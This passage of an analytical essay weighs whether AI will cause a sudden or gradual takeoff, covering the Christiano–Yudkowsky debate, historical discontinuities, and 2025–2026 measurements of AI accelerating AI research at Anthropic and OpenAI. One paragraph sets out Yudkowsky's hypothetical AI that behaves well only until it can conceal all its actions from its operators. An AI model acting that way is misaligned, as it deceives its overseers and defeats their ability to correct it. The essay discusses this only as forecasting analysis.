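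Christiano answered that AI could help people make more factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. He also expected trillions of dollars of investment in AI before the end. A lone prototype would then have to outdo an industry that had already found most of the easy improvements.

Christiano offered another measure, the speed of AI research itself. At some point AI would make the whole field twice as fast, even with every bottleneck taken into account. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they are, at a doubling time of around a year, and saw no reason why it would happen only once AI was doubling its abilities every ten seconds. He compared this to human culture, which overtook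 biological evolution as soon as it became faster. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know what anyone would put on the vertical axis of such a graph.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet. Christiano predicted that revenue from OpenAI's Codex, then a new program for writing code, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would much surprise him. Christiano then suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. He thought this very likely and Yudkowsky thought it hard to achieve, but Christiano noted that Yudkowsky couldn't win the bet until the world ended.

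Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, took a position closer to Yudkowsky's in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that people will probably lose the ability to influence how AI turns out well before economic growth speeds up. This is a good reason not to wait for GDP growth to rise before worrying, but it doesn't show that the change will be sudden. AI research could speed up measurably over several years while output stayed on its trend.

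Yudkowsky's forecast also makes his view hard to test. If GDP, revenue and investment can all look normal until the last day, normal figures are no evidence against it. Christiano complained that people who claim events proved them right should say beforehand what they expect.

### What could cause a real break?

One possible cause of a jump is a threshold in skill. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but nothing like 10% of the human impact. Evolution added only a few genes, and a brain selected for chipping flint and outwitting rivals turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering. AI researchers might come across a similarly small change with a large effect.

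Christiano replies that AI developers are trying to make useful systems, whereas evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful. So if general skill is valuable, developers will accept it in a weak, slow and expensive form and then improve it step by step. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* objects that human researchers miss simple things too. That is plausible, but fewer large and simple improvements should remain as more people and AI agents search for them.

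They disagree in the same way about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Yudkowsky says it contained little new technology and still broke the trend. Christiano attributes the jump to increased spending, because a large laboratory had taken over work previously done by individual programmers. He thinks AI research as a whole can't jump for the same reason, since companies already spend so much on it. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research totalled $100 billion over all previous years and then jumped to a trillion dollars in a single year.

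An AI system's behaviour can also change suddenly when its skill barely changes. Yudkowsky imagines a system whose goals conflict with its operators'. While it can conceal only 95% of what it does, it has a reason to behave well. Once it can conceal everything, it no longer has that reason.

Automating the last essential task could also cause a jump. Suppose AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. Research then goes ten times as fast. At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast, and at 100% people no longer limit it at all, so in theory the last 1% matters more than all the rest. Christiano expects that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will have been improving its output only modestly. This is because companies needn't wait for AI to do the last task well. If a person takes a week to choose the next experiment and an AI system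 makes a slightly worse choice in a minute, a company in a hurry will switch to the AI system before its choices are as good as the person's.

This reply fails if AI can't do the task at all or if the law requires a person to do it. Christiano accepts a version of the second case. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, and then one day change their minds. Lifting a rule that had held back capable AI systems for years would cause this kind of jump.

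Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy examines how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. Automating the last task would look like a jump only if AI made most of this progress very quickly.

A large stock of chips could enlarge a jump caused by AI crossing a skill threshold, but it can't produce a jump if skill rises gradually. The LessWrong discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* brings up an argument by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg about "hardware overhang". If the right software arrives last, the chips to run it on a huge scale will already exist. A company with enough chips for seven million AI workers could run that many from the start. But those chips are already in use, and the models running on them before the breakthrough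 would already be doing part of the work.

Delays in the loop would soften any of these breaks. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares loops of different lengths:

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | about three months to train a new model | about 50% |
| Software and chip design | many months to bring new designs into production | about 75% |
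| Software, chip design and chip production | years to build new factories | about 90% |

The percentages are rough guesses that don't account for obstacles such as regulation or war. The most sudden kind of explosion is also the least likely by these estimates. Forethought also considers it fairly plausible that software would quickly improve about a thousandfold before progress slowed, with slower explosions involving chips to follow. That would look like a jump in AI capability but a curve in the economy.

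### How often do technologies jump?

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, arrived at once. Jumps of 10 to 100 years counted as moderate, and bigger ones as large. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had a large one.

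Many of these jumps depend on uncertain data about the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts only ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The blog post *A prior for technological discontinuities* quotes a figure of 32% for the share of trends studied by AI Impacts with at least one such jump. The post's own survey found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. On the post's assumption that only a third of those would meet a stricter standard, the share falls to 8%.

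AI Impacts' (2015) figure is certainly too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. They therefore treat it as a loose upper limit for similar trends. So large jumps are uncommon, but not so rare that a good specific argument for one should be dismissed.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also misses some that would matter for AI. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, a discovery that made them a hundred times as efficient overnight would amount to only five years of progress. AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump, though it could multiply an AI workforce by a hundred. The study also leaves out abilities that go from nothing to something, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes them because they are infinitely large on its measure. The first AI system able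 to do some essential research task might be such a case.

A jump in one technology does not necessarily cause a jump in the growth of the whole economy. *Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times from the year 0 onward, and each doubling took at least about a third as long as the one before. Christiano's test for gradual growth requires at least a quarter, so on this record the Industrial Revolution was gradual by his standard.

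Kokotajlo searched estimates of past output for cases where output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. One case seems to fit, because output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. He doesn't count it, because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200 and then declined.

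## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show?

If AI workers are speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first in the daily work of AI companies, then in their models, later in what their customers produce, and last in GDP. AI systems now do many times more of the work at AI companies than in early 2025, and at one of those companies AI progress seems to have become about twice as fast. World GDP is still growing at about its usual rate.

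### AI at work in AI companies

Most figures on the first step come from the companies themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that its records attribute to Claude. This probably understates the share, because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other programs.

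However, lines of code are a poor measure of work. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to it for that long.

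Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimates depend on how accurately Claude rates its own independence.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company bases the claim on records of how its research staff use AI agents. Until June 2026, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

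Spending rose just as steeply. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, up from about $50 in April and $150 in June on a chart that Willison (2026) describes. He guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

But 3.1 days of agent time do not replace 3.1 days of human work. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks whose true outcome could be established. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning, and people still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

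### What agents achieve alone

To measure how much agents contribute without human help, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent would achieve more for the same money, and above it the person would. METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition to train a copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible that Cunningham and Shetty also studied.

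1. METR first estimated what people's improvements cost. Interviews with two leading contributors, together with an AI system's estimates of the effort behind each record, implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.
2. It then set six AI models to work on the record from March 2026, which stood at 85.56 seconds. Each run could last five days, use 32 H100 chips and cost up to $10,000.
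3. Finally, it repeated the timing of every claimed improvement many times, because training times vary and an agent that tries hundreds of changes will sometimes just get lucky.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have achieved nothing. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The competition's maintainer judged about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's good enough to accept. He praised one change to how the program loads data but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the competition, so the agents' contribution was small by comparison.

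The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement is assumed to cost people. If it costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The size of the improvement, which was at most 1.5%, doesn't depend on this assumption.

This result may understate what agents can do now. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The agents also started from a program that earlier agents had improved, so some of the easiest improvements may already have been made. Companies mostly use agents with people, a combination that METR did not test.

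As the human contributors cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1% reduction surprisingly took about the same amount of work as the last. In Jones's equation, this means that β was close to 0 and ideas were hardly getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Its estimates of people's hours are also rough, and they leave out most of the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contributors borrowed.

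In an earlier note, METR (2026) examined the four records that the competition credits to AI agents. None depended on a deep idea, but neither did most of the recent human records, so four cases are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One agent, Station, found that the program had not been applying one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

Anthropic's internal test of the same skill shows a much larger improvement. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The difference between 52-fold and 1.5% probably comes mostly from the starting point. Anthropic warns that its figure depends on how much room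 for improvement the original code leaves, and the NanoGPT program was already about 30 times as fast as its first version.

Agents have done worse on tasks that cannot be scored automatically. Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it must use judgement to choose goals. An agent might therefore carry out every step of a research project and still produce results that experts in the field would not accept.

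METR found the same weakness when it added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models' judgement may nevertheless be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better step than the researcher in 51% of cases, and five months later Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64%. But this selection favoured the models, and another Claude model judged the answers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Such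 models are already useful for catching mistakes, but a company that let them make every decision would replace many good choices with worse ones.

### Has AI progress become faster?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising faster before AI agents were doing much research. Epoch AI found that it rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Ten months after that date, Claude was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so AI workers can hardly have caused the change. Since then, the best score among public models has risen by a steady 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the models and dates compared, while agents took over most of the coding.

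METR's time horizons also show a speed-up, but they are harder to interpret. METR estimates each horizon from a curve fitted to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths. The horizon used to double about every seven months, and according to Anthropic it has recently doubled about every four.

Some of that change came from the tasks. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 without any new models. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the trend line steeper.

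The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks that the model often fails, and the set has too few of those for the strongest models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is below the 16-hour limit but still very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives it as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

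Measured growth also depends on the chosen success rate. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, the 50% horizon grew from 4.9 to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon grew only from 49 to 70 minutes. The 80% horizon matters more to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Estimates of shorter horizons can also rest on few tasks. The post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models' horizons were passing through in 2025.

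A deeper problem with time horizons is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI systems by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

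Anthropic's best model could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Progress in the second year could still have been just as fast or faster, because much of the first year's gain was on the easy stretch.

In November, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some of them are still growing exponentially. That would fit continued fast progress, but exponential growth in time horizons is not a sign that AI is speeding up its own development.

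### What METR found inside Anthropic

The public figures leave out models that a company uses for its own research but hasn't released. To include them, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 employees. It measured capability with Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR compared this pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

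The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. The table combines figures from Infobae, The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
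| METR's estimate, with those models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

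That makes the finding easier to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statements. In September, the company said in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks, that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, and a factor of 1.7 is below two. But METR's interval includes factors above two. The estimate was also raised by the newest models, which were not yet public and are the most likely to matter for what comes next.

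Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

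The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so gains on other work could be smaller than the index shows. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the later speed-up was a return to normal.

METR still takes the result seriously as a warning. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

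Employees think AI helps them far more than this. In informal polls in October, those using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. Honest estimates this high could also fit a twofold speed-up, because if human labour has a weight of one third in research, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, making it 12 times as productive raises total research effort only 2.3-fold.

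### A higher level or a rising rate?

A faster average pace since October 2025 could reflect a single jump, a pace that rose once and then stayed constant, or a pace that is still rising. Only a pace that keeps rising would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the usual pace before and after it. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

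He also points to successive estimates of the speed-up, which rose from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9. If adding newer models keeps raising the average, the latest models must be improving faster than the earlier ones. But the 95% interval for the last estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes both earlier estimates, so the sequence is consistent with a rising pace but doesn't show one. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, each ECI point raised research productivity by at most about 9%, while a self-sustaining loop would have required 15%.

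The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September that AI had raised the level of capability but not its growth rate. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. He compared the length of real research tasks that agents complete at OpenAI with forecasts, including the one in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research takes off in 2027. Between June and October, the length of tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied.

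Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, because a computer has to be able to score them. METR's own findings support him, since agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. METR also compares agents with people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code would finish many of the tasks sooner.

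Naam's data can't settle whether progress has sped up, however. Researchers decide which jobs to give to agents, and they hand over harder ones as agents improve. OpenAI reports this change in 2026. Agents could therefore improve while their success rate stays flat. The data also cover only four months, and from August OpenAI required staff to run its strongest model in more restricted settings. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do at work, but weaker evidence about the trend.

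### How computing power can hide or imitate feedback

Even an undisputed acceleration would not prove that AI workers caused it, because AI companies have also been buying far more chips, and progress from chips can look like progress from AI workers.

The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. Its explanation is that companies have since then put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget.

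To illustrate how strong this effect can be, suppose a company's total computing power grows fourfold a year, and the share it gives to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold over those two years, or about 28-fold a year. When the share stops rising, growth falls back to fourfold a year. Skills that depend on this training would improve very quickly for two years and then more slowly, and a plot of only those two years would look something like an intelligence explosion.

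More chips can also make researchers look more productive. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 and rose together with the use of AI agents, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. The same problem affects the figure of 3.1 agent-days per human workday. If the company ran more agents because it spent more on chips, the growth of its AI workforce came from investment and would stop when the investment did. The growth would be a sign of the software loop only if better software let the same chips do more work.

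Computing power can hide a feedback effect as well. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, each doubling of training compute, or of algorithmic efficiency, adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. Imagine the following change from one year to the next:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4-fold (9 points) | 2.5-fold (6 points) |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold (6 points) | 4-fold (9 points) |
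| Total gain on the ECI | 15 points | 15 points |

The index rises by 15 points in both years, even though software improves 50% faster in the second. The steady public trend therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that AI workers are already speeding up algorithmic progress. To find out, researchers need separate figures for training compute, experimental compute and efficiency, which companies mostly keep secret. METR's assessment is valuable mainly because it used some of these figures. But its confident statement is about training compute, and growth in experimental compute could also speed up research.

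### From code to GDP

Code output has surged outside AI companies too. Anthropic reports that GitHub, where programmers build most of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. At that rate, a full year would bring about 14 times as many changes as 2025. But more code doesn't necessarily give users much more software that they want.

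If the weak-links argument is right, releases of new software should grow much less than the volume of code. If coding is half the work of making a release and becomes three times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.5 times as fast, because deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it take as long as before. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Even if better tools removed all these delays, demand for new apps would still be limited.

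Developers are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, and participants in a later METR survey estimated a roughly twofold gain. But that figure is also self-reported, and the 2025 experiment showed that developers can mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

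There is no sign yet of economy-wide growth beyond the ordinary range. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, slightly below the 3.7% a year it averaged from 2000 to 2019. In the United States, official figures show output per hour of work growing by roughly 2% to 3% a year over the same two years, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than during the computer boom around 2000.

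Even this modest growth includes spending on AI as well as gains from using it. Building a data centre in the United States counts as investment, and so as part of GDP, whether or not the computers turn out to be useful. Suppose companies spend $300 billion more on data centres than the year before, in an economy that produces $30 trillion. GDP rises by 1% if they buy everything at home, but by only 0.5% if half the extra spending goes on imported chips and other equipment, because GDP leaves out what other countries produce. If spending stays at that level the following year, it adds nothing to that year's growth.

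If using AI raised productivity, firms that buy AI services would produce more with the same staff and equipment, and the gain would last after the building stopped. Total factor productivity captures this better than output per hour because it subtracts the contribution of new buildings and machines. But it is hard to measure, and economists often revise it years later.

A real acceleration in AI would also be slow to show up in GDP, because a small industry can double every year without changing GDP growth by more than it normally varies.

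## What evidence would tell the views apart?

GDP would show which view is right only after the fact. The three views also imply different developments inside AI companies, which would be visible sooner. None of the views has an agreed forecast, but the table lists what each most naturally implies for the next few years.

| Measurement | Explosion view | Accelerating-trend view | Steady-growth view | Which views agree? |
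|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress on a fixed stock of chips | speeds up once AI does most of the research | speeds up at first, then waits for more chips and money | slows as ideas get harder to find | none |
| Effect of each new model on research speed | a bigger percentage gain each time | a fairly constant gain | a shrinking gain, as people do the remaining tasks | none |
| Order in which sectors speed up | AI research, then other digital work, then physical industry | software, chips, energy and construction at nearly the same time | digital work improves, and most other sectors don't speed up | explosion and steady-growth, at first |
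| GDP growth | normal, then 30% a year or more | rises over several years to 5%, 10% and beyond | stays at 2% to 3% | explosion and steady-growth, at first |
| Benchmark scores, reliability and AI's share of coding | rise | rise | rise | all three |

The last row covers most of what makes the news. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that within a few years AI will be about 95% reliable at many tasks it used to complete 1% to 5% of the time, but that this will not cause drastic changes. Even a very large gain in reliability would therefore fit the steady-growth view.

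Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of a vaccine, but somebody still has to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to each person. All three views therefore allow digital work to pull ahead of physical work. The order in which sectors speed up can help tell the views apart only after that, by showing whether factories, power stations and laboratories follow, and how soon.

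*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several published growth scenarios, ranging from Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth to Aschenbrenner's suggestion of growth of 30% or more by the end of this decade. A Goldman Sachs study, in which AI raises world output by 7% over ten years, is much closer to the low end.

An acceleration in software progress would not refute everyone who expects steady growth. Karpathy could accept that progress is accelerating inside AI companies and still expect GDP to grow by 2% a year.

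### Varying labour and compute separately

The explosion view depends on extra AI researchers being useful without extra chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tested this with two analyses of the same company data and got opposite answers. Better statistical analysis of such data may not help much.

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers compute budgets of different sizes and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of research labour. Because this experiment would be expensive to run with people, they suggest using AI workers instead. An even cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

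However, doubling the labour would reveal little about the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same compute, assuming both start with equal weight and progress is proportional to research effort.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Twice the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
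| 0.5 | 1.33 times as fast | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no limit |

No manager could tell 1.40 from 1.41, but a hundredfold increase in labour would make the difference between the cases clear. Only AI workers make an increase of that size affordable. But if the AI agents choose poor research directions, labour would look less useful than it might later become.

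If a hundred times the labour only doubled the pace of progress, that would be strong evidence against the explosion view. It would not rule out the accelerating-trend view, since AI workers could still earn the money for more chips. If the pace rose tenfold or more, the steady-growth view's argument from experimental compute would fail.

An elasticity just below 1 would be harder to interpret. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works out the case in the table's second row, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast. That speedup is finite, but a year's progress at today's rate would take only about 12 days.

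Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. But the final check requires a training run at the scale of the best models, which very few organisations can afford.

Ho and Whitfill's third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train an old design on new data and a new design on old data, and compare the gains. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would look less likely if most of the progress came from data. One commenter on their post would rather track whether AI is overcoming specific weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than people do.

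The historical record may already contain some evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose checking whether important advances come mostly from the companies with the most chips, which would suggest that compute limits progress, or repeatedly from the same researchers, which would suggest that talent does.

### What AI companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI workers, and how fast each is growing. Outsiders could then weight the growth rates by spending to get the growth of research effort, and use that to calculate the return to research.

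Ho and Whitfill made a rough version of this calculation for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With two thirds of the weight on compute, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while efficiency improved about threefold. This gives a return of 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. If the supply of chips were fixed, only labour's one-third weight would count, and the return would fall to about 0.3. But they had to estimate the weight on compute, and they left out AI workers.

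Data on spending on AI labour would be especially useful because it gives another way to estimate how much each new model helps. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) helps about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the old model. If a company divides its budget sensibly, 1% more AI labour should raise research effort by 1% times AI labour's share of the budget.

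If AI workers take up a tenth of the research budget, one more ECI point raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. To reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15%, AI workers would have to take up at least half of the budget. If algorithms are improving as fast as the newest estimate suggests, the threshold is 7% and about a quarter of the budget could be enough. So a company that spent 5% of its research budget on AI workers would probably be far from a self-sustaining loop, no matter how much code they wrote. The conversion between ECI points and copies is uncertain because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

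A randomised trial could measure the effect of a better model more directly. A company would give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, and compare their progress. A 15% difference in research effort would be hard to detect with models one point apart, but over five points the same threshold compounds to a doubling, which should be visible. If labour has a weight of one third, people would have to become eight times as productive to produce that doubling.

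Repeating the trial with each generation would show whether the gain per point was growing. If the gain stayed well below the threshold while AI took over more tasks, that would count against the explosion view, whereas a rise past the threshold would count against the claim that the remaining human tasks hold back overall progress.

Better efficiency figures would also help, since efficiency was the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. But companies have published little about their models' training compute since 2024.

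Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports, to officials and independent auditors if not to the public. The reports would include AI systems' share of research contributions and the pace of efficiency gains. These figures could reveal the start of an intelligence explosion.

### A hyperbola or a new growth mode?

Even if growth sped up for several years, we could not tell from the growth figures alone whether it would keep speeding up. The table compares the continuously compounded growth rates of two hypothetical economies that both start at 4%. In the first, output follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite after ten years. In the second, a new industry makes up 2.9% of output at the start and grows at a constant 38% a year, while everything else grows at 3%.

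| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 20% | 40% | infinite |
| New growth mode | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 8.1% | 9.8% | 11.9% | 14% | 17% | 20% |

For the first five years, the two economies' growth rates differ by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point, and statisticians often revise GDP figures by more than that. The difference becomes obvious only around year eight, two years before the hyperbola goes to infinity. The second economy's growth rate levels off at 38%.

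Tadepalli's definition of a software explosion has the same difficulty. It requires the growth rate to keep rising as the technology improves and never level off, which nobody can observe in a finite record.

Looking at each part of the economy separately works better than looking at the total. In the second economy, the new industry grows at a constant 38%. A rising rate would be evidence of feedback, unless companies were just spending more on chips. Tests with fixed compute rule out that explanation, so they are more informative than any curve fitted to the totals.

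### Signs in the wider economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear before growth explodes. If computers can replace labour easily enough, firms should buy more of them as they get cheaper. Capital's share of national income should then rise towards 100%, information technology should become a growing share of capital, and productivity growth should speed up. Fast-improving products should also take a growing share of consumer spending.

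Most of these signs were missing. Productivity growth was not speeding up, and industries whose prices fell quickly were not coming to dominate consumer spending. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but too slowly to bring a singularity for many decades. Nordhaus's data predate commercial large language models, so his results describe earlier computers better than AI workers.

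The tests are still useful because they measure how well machines can replace people. In the weak-links calculation, as machines get better at a task, its share of spending shrinks if the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and grows if the elasticity is above 1. So if AI took over many tasks and spending on those tasks fell as a share of income, that would support the steady-growth view. A large and lasting rise in capital's share of income would count against it.

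AI companies' revenue now roughly triples each year, even though a given level of AI performance gets much cheaper. An explosion would require spending to rise as prices fall, but spending on any successful new product rises while people are still adopting it. Nordhaus's tests also can't distinguish the explosion view from the accelerating-trend view, because machines replace labour in both.

### What interest rates imply

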